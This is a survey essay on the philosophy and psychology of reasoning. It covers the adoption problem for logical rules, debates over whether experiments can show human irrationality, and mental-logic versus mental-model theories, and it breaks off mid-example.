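*On the Adoption Problem and Meta-Logical Monism* (Santelli, Toranzo Calderón and Erenfryd, 2022) sets out and criticises Suki Finn's explanation of why some rules can't be adopted. In Finn's view, all rules of inference share one form: if the premises have a certain structure, infer a certain conclusion. The form is general, so using a rule takes something like universal instantiation to see that it covers the case at hand. It is also conditional, so using a rule takes something like modus ponens to get from the "if" to the "then". Adjunction, for instance, lets people infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q* taken separately. Someone who can already take both of these steps can apply adjunction as soon as they hear it. But universal instantiation and modus ponens have the same form as every other rule, so a person must already be able to reason with them to apply them from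 a statement.

Finn holds that these are the only two rules nobody can adopt. Others have added adjunction, and Cohnitz and Nicolai explain why it is a borderline case. Applying a rule with several premises already takes adjunction if a person must first join the premises with "and", but not if the person can hold them side by side. So the exact list depends partly on how logicians write the rules.

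Finn also concludes that logicians may invent systems without modus ponens, but need versions of both rules in the background to work with any system at all. Santelli and colleagues find a tension in this. The background rules must resemble the stated ones closely enough to deserve the same names, but they must also work without anyone using further rules to apply them, which stated rules can't do. This seems right, and it suggests that Harry lacks an ability rather than a higher-level rule.

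Fairbank and Hlobil trace the whole problem to four claims that can't all be true:

- To adopt a principle rationally is to start inferring by it, in virtue of accepting it, when one couldn't before.
- To do this, a person must use the principle as a premise in another inference.
- For some principles, that other inference is already an instance of the principle.
- People can rationally adopt any logical principle.

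Kripke, Birman and Finn reject the claim that people can adopt every principle. Most of their critics would rather reject one of the other claims, or at least show that losing a few principles does little damage.

### How much of logic is affected

Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that the problem hardly ever arises in real disputes about logic. They imagine someone who has never inferred "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". A friend tells this person that if a description is true of a thing, then there is something of which it is true. The person puts "white" and "this piece of paper" into the pattern, then uses modus ponens to infer "something is white". The procedure isn't circular, because no step uses the new rule.

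The procedure does require modus ponens and an ability to substitute expressions into a general pattern. Cohnitz and Nicolai say that substitution is weaker than full universal instantiation and that all speakers of a language have it. People who understand "Sam kisses Martin" also understand "Martin kisses Sam", which requires them to take a sentence apart and replace its parts. This is plausible, and it makes Harry a very strange person, since he understands what his friend says to him.

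Most proposals to revise logic also remove rules instead of adding them. Intuitionists, who reject the law of excluded middle, ask other logicians to stop relying on it, so there is no new rule to adopt. A reformer couldn't add a new general rule to the standard logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" without allowing people to infer anything from anything. An intuitionist who wanted to accept standard logic would have to adopt the rule that takes "not not *p*" to *p*, and the procedure works for that rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai concede that someone with no rules couldn't adopt unrestricted modus ponens, but they doubt that anyone could reason without some form of it.

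But they may make subtraction look too easy. They say that in the simplest case, a person just disregards the old rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a logician who rejects modus ponens but keeps inferring by it. The adoption problem doesn't arise for her, yet her case shows that a built-in rule might persist after a person stops believing in it.

Fiore reaches a similar conclusion while keeping to the strict definition of adoption. His character Carrie instantiates and detaches like anyone else, but she has never inferred "*p* or *q*" from *p*. Someone shows her a truth table and persuades her that if she accepts a statement, she may join any other statement to it with "or". She applies this to her own name and concludes "My name is Carrie or 0 = 1". She now infers this way because she accepted the principle. So Kripke's problem, even if genuine, doesn't rule out revising one's logic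 by accepting principles. Carrie can also give up a rule, such as Putnam's distributive law, when a teacher convinces her that it isn't valid.

Fiore also describes Barry, who applies a general statement to particular cases if it is about statements, but suspends judgement if it is about anything else. He will infer from "all contradictions are false" that a particular contradiction is false, but he won't infer from "all ravens are black" that a particular raven is black. When Barry accepts universal instantiation, he can use it, because the principle is about statements. He can then complete all seven steps of the reasoning that Harry couldn't complete. By Birman's definition he hasn't adopted the rule, since he was already making some inferences of that kind. Fiore calls it weak adoption and argues that this is the notion that matters for revising logic, because Barry's reasoning has changed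 in a useful way. That seems fair, since people who want to improve their reasoning usually start with a partial grasp of a rule, as Barry does.

Carrie can now recall the new rule and apply it step by step, using rules she already had, though she may find it odd each time. That is different from having the new rule built in. Kripke seems to have thought that applying a rule this way wasn't really reasoning. Cohnitz and Nicolai reasonably question this, since people often correct their intuitive inferences by reflecting on general principles. If Carrie used the rule often enough, it might become automatic, but the repetition would then be part of the explanation, and Birman's definition of adoption excludes that.

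### Hiring a coach

Michael Devitt and Jillian Rose Roberts think the real mistake is excluding training. Inferring is a skill, and accepting a principle is knowledge about that skill. Athletes learning the Fosbury Flop, a way of going over a high-jump bar backwards, begin with instructions about the approach and take-off, which they follow repeatedly until they no longer need them. If instructions alone had to explain the skill, nobody could learn to jump, type or play chess from instructions either.

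Devitt and Roberts think people most likely infer by built-in rules, much as an old mechanical calculator adds without containing any description of addition. They say psychologists haven't settled the question.

They next consider having Harry train himself, and find that he can't. If he keeps telling himself to infer an instance from some universal statement he believes, he will draw many pointless conclusions about random objects and miss the ones he needs. He needs an instruction that specifies when to make the inference: if he wants to know about a thing, believes that it is an F, and believes that all Fs are G, he should infer that it is G. Because this instruction is general and conditional, following it requires the abilities he is trying to acquire.

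A coach gets around this by choosing when Harry should make an inference. Harry believes that all the animals in a certain film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and he is wondering about Alex. The coach says, "Infer that Alex talks," which is a simple command about one case, and Harry obeys. After many examples, he begins to make such inferences unprompted. Devitt and Roberts count the change as rational because accepting the principle led Harry to hire the coach.

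This is a believable account of how someone might learn a rule. It is less convincing as an account of adoption, because Harry's acceptance of the principle explains why he came to the lessons but not why they worked. A child who had never heard of universal instantiation could do the same exercises with the coach and would presumably end up with the same skill. Devitt and Roberts admit that the learning itself is largely "arational", and say this is true of every skill. So they and Birman may agree about everything that happens to Harry and disagree only about whether it happens "in virtue of" his accepting the principle.

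Devitt and Roberts also concede that Harry must already understand the command to infer, which means he makes other kinds of inference. If he didn't understand it, he might learn only to associate Alex with talking. They find it hard to imagine a creature that is advanced enough to understand the principle of universal instantiation but does not yet infer by it, and they allow that adoption might be psychologically impossible for such a creature.

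### What Harry means by "all"

In *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2023) find two weak points in the original argument. One is the assumption that Harry must be able to instantiate before he hears the principle. They ask why hearing it couldn't simultaneously give him the ability to apply it to ravens and to itself.

The other is the assumption that a rule can guide people only if they infer from it what to do. Like Boghossian's tennis player, someone who resolves to answer every urgent email as it arrives may simply do so, without inferring anything from the resolution. Defenders of the taking condition already need such guidance to be possible, to stop the regress that threatens their view. But Boghossian and Wright don't explain here how it works, and Fairbank and Hlobil report that nobody has found it easy to explain.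 So Boghossian and Wright have shown that the argument has a gap, but not that Harry could adopt the rule.

They then raise a different problem, which doesn't need either assumption. The principle that Harry hears contains the word "all" or an equivalent, which he has to understand. Perhaps he can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he never goes from "all" to a particular case. If so, he will understand "all universal statements imply their instances" in the same limited way, and he will learn nothing from it about any particular statement. Or perhaps his understanding of "all" already commits him to the instances, and the principle only makes him aware of that. Similarly, people who understand "taller than" may realise for the first time, without adopting a new rule, that if Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, Ann is taller than Cy.

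Boghossian and Wright think this problem could affect every logical word that people can explain only by using that word, possibly including "and", "or", "not" and "if". The argument is most persuasive for "all" and "if", because it is hard to state any rule without them. But the rule that Carrie learned mentions "or" in quotation marks and doesn't use it, so she can understand the rule without yet knowing everything that "or" permits. The new problem therefore seems to cover about the same rules as the old one while better explaining why Harry makes no progress.

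### Whether experience could overturn a rule

Boghossian and Wright separate two ideas in Quine's claim that logic is revisable. The first is that people's logic is justified by its contribution to successful science. Kripke's original problem doesn't affect this idea, because the justification doesn't depend on how people acquired the rules. The second is that experience could give people a good reason to abandon any rule.

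Suppose a theory's prediction fails, and scientists consider blaming a rule of logic instead of the theory. They have to use logic to show that the theory conflicts with the result. If their reasoning depends on the suspect rule, then doubting the rule also removes their reason for believing there is a conflict.

Joshua Schechter objects that such a witness can still be informative. If Fred swears that he is unreliable, we can conclude that he is, because even if he were reliable, his statement would be true. Boghossian and Wright answer that a failed prediction always has other possible causes. If the rule is sound, one of those caused the failure, so assuming that the rule is sound doesn't imply that it is unsound. This answer works as long as there are other possible causes, and in science there nearly always are.

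For most rules, scientists can avoid the difficulty by writing the rule down as an extra premise and testing it along with the rest. They then need only modus ponens and some form of instantiation to derive the conflict. They can't do this for modus ponens and instantiation, though they could restrict them, for instance by allowing modus ponens only when the statement it starts from isn't itself a conditional. But a restricted rule still applies to every case that meets its conditions, so people who follow it are still using instantiation and modus ponens at some level.

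Devitt and Roberts suggest a partial solution, which is that a decision to replace a rule would be more secure if both the old rule and the new one supported it. This could help when the new rule is good enough to repeat the derivation, but not when someone wants to reason without any form of modus ponens.

So Quine was probably wrong that every part of logic is open to revision, but the exceptions are few. They don't include excluded middle or the distributive law, which Putnam proposed giving up. Boghossian and Wright have a separate doubt about whether anyone could think with the versions of "and" and "or" that his proposal may require.

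### Change without accepting a principle

The adoption problem concerns one way of changing how someone reasons, which is accepting a principle and inferring by it for that reason. Fairbank and Hlobil point out that its defenders needn't deny that people's logic can change, or that people can learn to reason logically. Drill, imitation and conditioning might all give someone a basic rule. Training might also give a language model one by adjusting its weights, which doesn't depend on the model accepting anything.

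If nobody can get the basic rules by accepting them, then everyone who has them got them in some other way, but the argument doesn't show how. Devitt and Roberts suppose that human ancestors were inferring by logical rules millions of years before anyone stated one. On their view, this ability came partly from evolution and partly from picking up what worked, as children pick up how to throw a ball. If so, a rule that nobody can adopt might still be partly learned.

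Philosophers still disagree about whether a change in reasoning produced by drill can be rational. Some hold that if a person had good reason to accept a principle, the resulting change in practice is rational however it comes about. On that view, even a change produced by brain surgery could be rational, provided that Harry chose the surgery because he accepted the principle. Devitt and Roberts accept this but find surgery less interesting than coaching, because surgery isn't a way of learning. Birman would count neither surgery nor coaching as adoption. A teacher can give a pupil like Harry exercises without settling this dispute.

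## Whether human beings must be rational

Harry is a philosopher's invention, and nearly everyone who argues about him assumes that real people already have the basic rules. But from the 1960s on, psychologists found that intelligent adults often fail short problems about "if" and "and", and tend to make the same mistakes. Some concluded that ordinary people's capacity to reason is itself defective, and several philosophers replied that no experiment could show this.

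### Four cards and a bank teller

Peter Wason published the selection task in 1966. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) describes a typical version. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, C, 5 and 4. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether a card with a vowel on one side always has an odd number on the other.

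The answer is E and 4. An even number behind the E would refute the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 4. Most people choose the E, but a majority leave out the 4. Many also choose the 5, which can't refute the claim. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) reports that in a similar experiment by Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, only 5 of 128 university students (4%) answered correctly. Some participants then uncovered the card they had ignored and saw that it refuted the claim. Many of them agreed that the claim was false but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see that card.

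People do much better with some other rules of the same logical form. When envelopes replaced the cards and the rule was "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 of 24 people chose correctly.

The probability of *A* and *B* together is never greater than the probability of *A*, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. Among people with no background in statistics, 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". So did 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science. But if 10 of every 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 10 can be feminist bank tellers.

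Perhaps people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, which would make their ranking reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by rewording the statement to make explicit that Linda might or might not be a feminist. The error rate fell from 85% to 57%, so misreading may explain about a third of the errors, but not the rest.

Samuels and colleagues call the bleakest reading of such results the pessimistic interpretation. On this view, people make these mistakes because their underlying competence lacks the right rules, not because they slip in applying rules they have.

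### Cohen's argument

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that psychologists were underestimating people. His *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008) points out that the students who fail these tests are the people modern societies recruit to run their most sophisticated institutions. This is a reason for suspicion, but his main argument is meant to show that no experiment could reveal a faulty competence.

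Cohen builds on Nelson Goodman's account of what justifies a rule of inference, which Stich and Nisbett (1980) summarise in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*. People drop a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Once their rules and inferences agree, both are justified. John Rawls later named this state reflective equilibrium. Stich reconstructs Cohen's argument as follows.

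1. The evidence for a theory of how people ought to reason consists of intuitions, or "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something does or doesn't follow in a particular case.
2. Logicians justify such a theory by finding the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions. They can tolerate scattered exceptions, as physicists tolerate gases that deviate a little from the ideal gas laws.
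3. Human reasoning competence is the ability that produces these intuitions. To describe it, psychologists must also find the simplest principles that fit most of them.
4. So the theory of how people ought to reason and the theory of their competence are the same theory.
5. So people's errors are always failures of performance, caused by such things as inattention or limited memory.

Cohen rules out the possibility that human competence is wrong. If a psychologist claimed that it included some absurd rule, Cohen would answer that the rule would produce intuitions in its own favour, and logicians would then have to revise their standards to fit. He can therefore accept any error rate, including 96% on the selection task. His view also allows competence to change. If people's untutored intuitions shifted over the centuries, the standards would shift with them.

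The intuitions in Cohen's first premise are already judgements about good and bad reasoning. Buckwalter and Stich (2011), in *Competence, reflective equilibrium, and dual-system theories*, therefore treat reflective equilibrium as a serious challenge to anyone who objects that facts about how people reason can't settle how they ought to reason.

### Bad rules that people endorse

Stich and Nisbett criticised Goodman's account the year before Cohen's paper appeared. They argued that people follow some bad rules and endorse them even on reflection. One such rule is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it goes without appearing. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, defended it in a logic textbook, where he wrote that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chances grow until they are close to certainty.

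Psychologists showed people figures in which 581 of 664 treated patients recovered, as did 287 of 328 untreated patients. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures give no reason to think that the treatment works. Many people concluded that it did work because so many treated patients had recovered, and they were prepared to defend this inference as a general rule. If reflective equilibrium justifies a rule, this rule and Coppée's are justified for the people who hold them.

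A defender of Goodman could reply that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that a teacher can often talk someone out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws could influence the next one. But they also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that after a long run of heads, a fair coin must produce extra tails to even things out. For moral reasons, they stopped before converting anyone. They conclude that more reflection could lead the same person to accept either the correct rule or the fallacy.

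That conclusion is a little hasty, because further thought can expose the mistake in the argument about extra tails. An early surplus of heads becomes a negligible share of the total as the tosses accumulate, even without extra tails. So people who reflect for long enough might well favour the correct rule. But this doesn't help Cohen, because intuitions that survive a course of instruction are no longer untutored.

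Defenders could instead insist that the gambler's rule is justified for the gambler, but Stich and Nisbett call this bizarre.

Stich and Nisbett first propose that a rule is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the relevant experts. They amend this because a person who thinks all the experts are wrong may be foolish but isn't contradicting herself. On their final view, calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. They accept that some disputes about reasoning could then not be resolved rationally.

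Comparing ordinary people with experts explains how most people could reason badly about probability, just as most people are bad at physics. But Coppée was presumably an expert by the standards of his day, and his rule was wrong. Expert agreement is usually good evidence that a rule is correct, but it can't make the rule correct.

### Whether everyone has the same competence

Stich later used Cohen's comparison with language against him. Linguists expect competence to vary, since French and Korean speakers know different grammars, and nobody asks which grammar is correct. But Cohen assumes that everyone has the same competence in reasoning, and the only support Stich finds for this in Cohen's work is a brief suggestion that the competence may be innate.

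If competences do differ, Cohen's method produces several sets of standards. He could say that each set is right for the people who have it, or that the majority's set is right. Stich rejects both answers because a stupid inference doesn't become good by matching a person's competence, or most people's. For instance, most people expect the children of very tall parents to be as tall as their parents, although on average they are somewhat shorter. Stich's *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* argues more generally that reflective equilibrium can't decide between different ways of thinking.

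Stich acknowledges that whether people's competences differ is a question for experiments. He thinks the existing results make large differences very plausible, and he finds this encouraging because, if people acquire much of their competence, education can improve it, just as a child from Liverpool can learn to speak like an Oxford don.

Christopher Jepson, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett suggested in a 1983 response to Cohen that inductive reasoning, which goes from observed cases to general conclusions or predictions, is a skill rather than a competence. This would undermine the comparison with grammar. The speakers of a language can't all be wrong about its grammar, but everyone in a village can swim badly, and nobody would work out how to swim well by studying how the villagers swim without lessons. The suggestion fits reasoning about probability better than it fits the simplest deductive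 steps. Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens without being taught it, so Cohen's view remains fairly plausible for those steps.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), Edward Stein questions whether one process could determine both the standards of rationality and people's reasoning competence. He finds the idea appealing at first but concludes that it doesn't establish that humans are rational. His objection depends on a distinction, which philosophers first developed for ethics, between two kinds of reflective equilibrium.

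A narrow equilibrium contains only a person's considered judgements and the principles that systematise them. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares these principles to a grammar that describes what a speaker already knows. To reach a wide equilibrium, a person must also consider rival principles and "all relevant philosophical arguments" for them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*. A theory of competence needs only the narrow kind. If standards of reasoning need the wide kind, a person's competence can differ from those standards. For example, Coppée's rule might fit all of a gambler's inclinations, yet the gambler might reject it after studying probability.

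Cohen answers that standards of reasoning need only narrow equilibrium. He says logicians have to get their evidence from intuitions about particular cases, whatever they take their subject to be. He defended his argument against Stein in *A reply to Stein* (1994).

Cohen is probably right that the evidence has to start with intuitions, but a few intuitions can overturn many others. Anyone who accepts that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller can derive the rule that Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. About 85% of people break this rule when they rank the statements about her, which is hardly a "scattered" exception. Cohen has to say that the rule is part of people's competence and that most of them lapsed, but a theorist who fitted principles to the majority's rankings would reach the opposite conclusion. Narrow equilibrium doesn't seem to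 determine who is right.

### The argument from interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defend human rationality differently from Cohen, who takes for granted that people have beliefs and asks how anyone could justify the standards for assessing them. Davidson and Dennett start from what is involved in ascribing beliefs to someone at all. If a man says that it is raining and that he hates getting wet, then walks into the downpour without opening the umbrella in his hand, most observers would wonder whether he meant what he said before deciding that he reasons badly about rain.

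According to Dennett, ascribing beliefs and desires to something means treating it as an intentional system, which believes what it ought to believe given its senses, needs and history, and acts accordingly. When someone falls short of this ideal, there is no coherent description of what they believe. As Stich explains, this implies that people are rational if they have beliefs at all, not that they must be rational. Since inferring means forming new beliefs from old ones, nothing could infer irrationally on this view.

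Stich answers by citing the students who failed the selection task. They understood the instructions, believed that they needed to see certain cards, and vigorously defended this belief, and this description of them is coherent. He proposes that when people ascribe beliefs to someone, they assume only that the person is similar to them in relevant ways. People can easily describe the students' mistake because they can imagine making it. When someone seems to believe a blatant contradiction, however, they suspect a misunderstanding, because they can't imagine believing one themselves.

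Davidson's version relies on shared beliefs rather than an ideally rational system. He holds that an interpreter must share a large pattern of beliefs with the person being interpreted. He argues that most of those beliefs must be true, because an all-knowing interpreter could understand us and would therefore have to share most of our beliefs. Stich objects that this assumes what Davidson needs to prove, because the all-knowing interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were already true.

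The argument from interpretation is persuasive against the idea that there could be people who hardly ever make a good inference. Harry was puzzling for a similar reason, since it was unclear what he could mean by "all". But the argument sets only a minimum level of rationality, and someone who fails a card puzzle can still be far above it. It gives little support to Cohen's much stronger conclusion that competence contains no faults.

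Dennett also appeals to evolution. He argues that true beliefs generally help animals survive, so natural selection should favour ways of inferring that produce them, and that such ways are rational. Stich disputes both steps. Rats that fall ill from radiation after eating food with a distinctive flavour will avoid that flavour afterwards, even if the radiation came 12 hours after the meal. If most illnesses in the wild don't come from such food, a rat that does this is usually wrong about what made it ill, but avoiding the flavour may still keep it alive.

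A method can also work well in one setting and badly in another. Someone waiting for a lift is right to think that the longer they wait, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds. Stich and Nisbett suspect that people who commit the gambler's fallacy are applying this sensible expectation to dice.

### What individual differences show

Most of this debate concerned the typical answer to a problem. In the late 1990s the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked instead at who gave which answers. They reasoned that if errors were just momentary lapses, people who erred on the selection task would be no more likely than others to err on a different task.

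Two experiments compared students' scores on a range of reasoning problems with their results on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The first had about 180 participants and the second about 530. A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The last three tasks have negative correlations because a high score on them means more bias.

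| Task | What good reasoning required | Correlation with SAT, first experiment | Correlation with SAT, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judging validity when it conflicts with what is believable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Selection task | Choosing the cards that could refute a rule | 0.39 | not used |
| Statistical reasoning | Preferring a large survey to one vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
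| Argument evaluation | Keeping prior opinions out of the assessment | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Covariation | Using all four counts to judge whether two things are related | not used | 0.24 |
| Hypothesis testing | Changing one variable at a time | not used | −0.22 |
| Outcome bias | Judging a decision apart from how it turned out | not used | −0.17 |
| "If only" thinking | Ignoring how easily a better outcome comes to mind | not used | −0.21 |

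In the second experiment as a whole, the combined score correlated at 0.55 with the SAT. Scores on several of the reasoning tasks also correlated with one another, at about 0.25 to 0.40. Stanovich and West conclude that random lapses explain little of the gap between people's answers and the accepted standards.

Cohen can partly answer this objection. He sometimes counts errors caused by lasting limits, such as a small working memory, as performance errors, while Stanovich and West reserve that term for errors with temporary causes. A habitually careless person would also do badly on many tasks without lacking any rule of reasoning. So the correlations refute the claim that errors are random, but not every version of the claim that competence is sound.

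Limits on what people can compute explain only part of the gap, because on every task some students with below-average SAT scores found the accepted answer. Overconfidence had almost no relation to ability. The SAT is also an imperfect measure of mental capacity, since people who do well on it may have learned more logic and mathematics. The correlations alone can't show whether high scorers did better on the tasks because of better memory or better education.

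Stanovich and West also used their data to examine whether psychologists had applied the wrong standard. They used Paul Slovic and Tversky's principle that people who understand a correct rule more deeply should be more willing to accept it. If able students favour the usual standard, that is some evidence for it. On the Linda problem, the 121 students who committed the fallacy scored 82 points lower on the SAT, on average, than the 29 who avoided it. On one version of the selection task, the 17 students who answered correctly averaged 1,270, against 1,187 for the other 197. Students who gave the most common wrong answer, which some psychologists defend as a sensible way to gather evidence about a general rule, averaged only 1,195.

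The pattern reversed on a problem about medical testing. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be about 1 true positive and 50 false ones, so the chance is about 2%. Yet students who answered above 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10%. Explaining the standard solution also moved few people towards it.

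Stanovich and West take this as a sign that the standard might be wrong for such problems, and some philosophers question how far general rates apply to individual cases. But this problem specifies a person chosen at random, so the answer can be found by counting. Samuels and colleagues report that when researchers put a similar question to staff and students at Harvard Medical School, 45% answered 95% and only 18% gave an answer close to 2%. The able students seem more likely to be wrong than the standard, so their agreement with a standard is useful but fallible evidence for it.

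### Panglossians, Apologists and Meliorists

Stanovich calls people who think human reasoning is already as it should be Panglossians, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes this is the best of all possible worlds. Cohen is the standard example. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, in *Rethinking Rationality* (2012), trace the idea that humans are "intrinsically rational" to a venerable philosophical tradition. Panglossians explain apparent errors as lapses, as sensible answers to a different question, or as the psychologist's mistake about what counts as correct reasoning.

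Apologists accept the usual standard of rationality but hold that people reason as well as their limited memory and attention allow. Meliorists, such as Stich, think that people sometimes reason worse than they could, and that education can improve their reasoning.

Panglossians have so many explanations available that it is hard to see what would refute their view. Stanovich and West also point out that Panglossians question a psychologist's standard only when most people violate it. When most people give the expected answer, they never suggest that the experimenter and the participants might both be wrong.

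The three positions lead to different remedies. A consistent Panglossian could teach people to concentrate and write clearer questions, but would see no need to teach them better rules. An Apologist might give them pencil and paper. A Meliorist would teach them probability. The evidence on the selection task and the Linda problem favours the Meliorists somewhat, since some people without special training meet the usual standard, and ability alone doesn't determine which people do. But this evidence comes from comparing different people at one time. Researchers can only find out whether those who fail can learn to do better by teaching them and testing them again.

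## What psychological theories treat as built in and as learned

What a teacher can change depends on how people reason, and psychologists have proposed different mechanisms. Some argue that everyone's mind contains rules of logic. Others think that people imagine possibilities, alternate between two kinds of thinking, or use whichever method is worth the effort. Each theory treats some part of reasoning as built in and the rest as learned.

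### Piaget's stages

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children construct logical reasoning for themselves, rather than being born with it or taught it, in stages that always come in the same order. In his account, infants think by handling things. From about the age of two, children think with words and images, but appearances easily mislead them. From about seven, they reason logically about concrete objects, for instance when they arrange sticks by length. From about eleven or twelve, they begin to reason formally, working out what follows from a supposition on any subject. He thought the process behind these stages was also fixed, with children reorganising their thinking when it doesn't fit what they encounter.

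Johnson-Laird (1999), in *Deductive Reasoning*, credits Piaget with the first attempt to explain how people make deductions. He also describes a trend that fits the idea that reasoning develops gradually. Very young children take "if there is a circle, there is a triangle" to mean that both shapes are there. Slightly older children take it to mean "if and only if", and adolescents and adults can understand that a circle implies a triangle but not the reverse.

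The evidence for a uniform final stage is much weaker. Anyone who had reached it should be able to apply the same logic to any subject, but most adults fail Wason's selection task when it uses letters and numbers and pass it when it uses envelopes and stamps. Piaget conceded in 1972 that adults might reason formally only in fields they know well, such as their own trade. Some of the ability also appears earlier than the final stage should begin. In 1988 Maria Dias and Paul Harris found that children of about four to six could reason from premises such as "all cats bark" if the experimenter presented the premises as make-believe. Children may still construct their logic, but they don't seem to complete it in every subject at the same time.

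### Rules of logic in the mind

The idea that adults have a logic of their own survived after Piaget's theory of stages lost favor. Lance Rips, and separately Martin Braine and David O'Brien, developed it into theories of mental logic, which hold that people extract the logical form of what they hear and apply built-in rules to it. The rules resemble those of natural deduction, a method in logic with rules for introducing words such as "and" and "if" into an argument and for eliminating them, as modus ponens eliminates "if".

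Suppose an engineer knows that if a test is to continue, the turbine must be rotating fast enough, and sees that it isn't. The test must therefore stop. Johnson-Laird thinks that a failure to draw this conclusion probably contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. The pattern is called *modus tollens*, and in mental logic it has no rule of its own. The engineer has to construct a short proof:

1. Suppose that the test is to continue.
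2. Then the turbine is rotating fast enough (by modus ponens).
3. But it isn't rotating fast enough, which is a contradiction.
4. So the supposition is false, and the test is not to continue.

Longer proofs should be harder because they give people more chances to lose track. Modus tollens is not on the list of rules, so it needs a longer proof than modus ponens, which explains why people find it harder. However, theorists left it off the list partly because people find it hard. Some rules also have to be restricted because they could otherwise be applied for ever. The rule for introducing "and", for example, takes A and B to "A and B", then to "A and (A and B)", and so on. Rips's computer program, PSYCOP, prevents this by using such rules only to work backwards from the conclusion to be proved.

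On this view, the set of rules is fixed, but people can differ in how readily a rule comes to mind and how many steps they can manage. Braine and colleagues asked people to rate the difficulty of many inferences and used the ratings to estimate how accessible each rule was. The estimates predicted the ratings fairly well, but this is modest support because the researchers had fitted the estimates to those same ratings.

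If people accepted the premises of a built-in rule but didn't draw its conclusion, that would count against the theory of mental logic. Ruth Byrne (1989) seemed to find such a case. People who read "if he went fishing, he had fish for supper" and learn that he went fishing usually conclude that he had fish. Fewer do so if they also read "if he caught some fish, he had fish for supper", even though an extra premise can't make a valid argument invalid. Guy Politzer and Braine replied that the extra sentence makes people doubt the original conditional, but Byrne then reported the same effect without any loss of belief in that conditional. A defender of mental logic could still say that the rule produces the conclusion, but people don't state it because they have realized that he may have caught nothing.

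Extracting the logical form of a sentence is a further problem. In *David Copperfield*, Mr Micawber advises that spending sixpence less than one's income brings happiness and spending sixpence more brings misery. Putting this into logical form requires knowing how shillings and pence add up and that nobody is happy and miserable at once. Johnson-Laird (2010) points out in *Mental models and human reasoning* that no known procedure can extract the logical form of everyday sentences in general. If finding the form takes reasoning, the rules can't fully explain reasoning.

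### Imagined possibilities

In Johnson-Laird's own theory, people reason by building mental models rather than by applying such rules. They build the models from the meaning of a sentence and their general knowledge, and each model represents one possibility. A conclusion seems necessary to them if it holds in every model they have built. They can refute it by finding a counterexample, a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

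Working memory, which holds thoughts while a person uses them, has room for only a few models. People also save space by representing what is true in each possibility and leaving out what is false. For "if the test is to continue, the turbine is rotating", they start with one model in which both things hold and a vague reminder that there are other possibilities. If they fill in the rest, they have three:

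- The test is to continue, and the turbine is rotating.
- The test is not to continue, and the turbine is rotating.
- The test is not to continue, and the turbine isn't rotating.

The two theories agree about which inferences are valid, but they explain the errors differently.

| Inference from the conditional | Mental logic | Mental models |
|---|---|---|
| The test is to continue, so the turbine is rotating (valid) | Takes one rule | Holds in the first model |
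| The turbine isn't rotating, so the test is not to continue (valid) | Takes a short proof; people who lose track conclude nothing | Needs the model with neither; people who don't form it conclude nothing |
| The turbine is rotating, so the test is to continue (invalid) | No rule permits it; people accept it if they read "if" as "if and only if" | Holds in the first model; people accept it unless they look further |
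| The test is not to continue, so the turbine isn't rotating (invalid) | No rule permits it; the same misreading explains it | People accept it if the model with neither is the only other one they form |

*Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) reports that, with abstract content, about 60–70% of people accept the invalid inference from the turbine to the test, and about 40–60% accept the other one. Both theories can accommodate these rates. Changing the order of the premises is a better test between them. Modus tollens becomes easier when people read "the turbine isn't rotating" before the conditional. On the model theory, this is because they already have a negative case in mind and so are more likely to fill in the missing model, whereas the proof is equally long in either order.

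Spatial problems give similar results. Suppose a fork is to the left of a knife, a cup is in front of the fork, and a plate is in front of the knife. The cup must be to the left of the plate. Adding a spoon to the right of the knife leaves one possible layout. Adding it to the left of the knife instead leaves two, because the spoon could be on either side of the fork. The spoon is irrelevant and the proof is the same, but people make more errors when there are two layouts. Rips suggested that the irrelevant premise sidetracks people, but later experiments on the order of events found the same difference without any irrelevant premises.

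The best evidence for the model theory is an error that it predicted. People hear that only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

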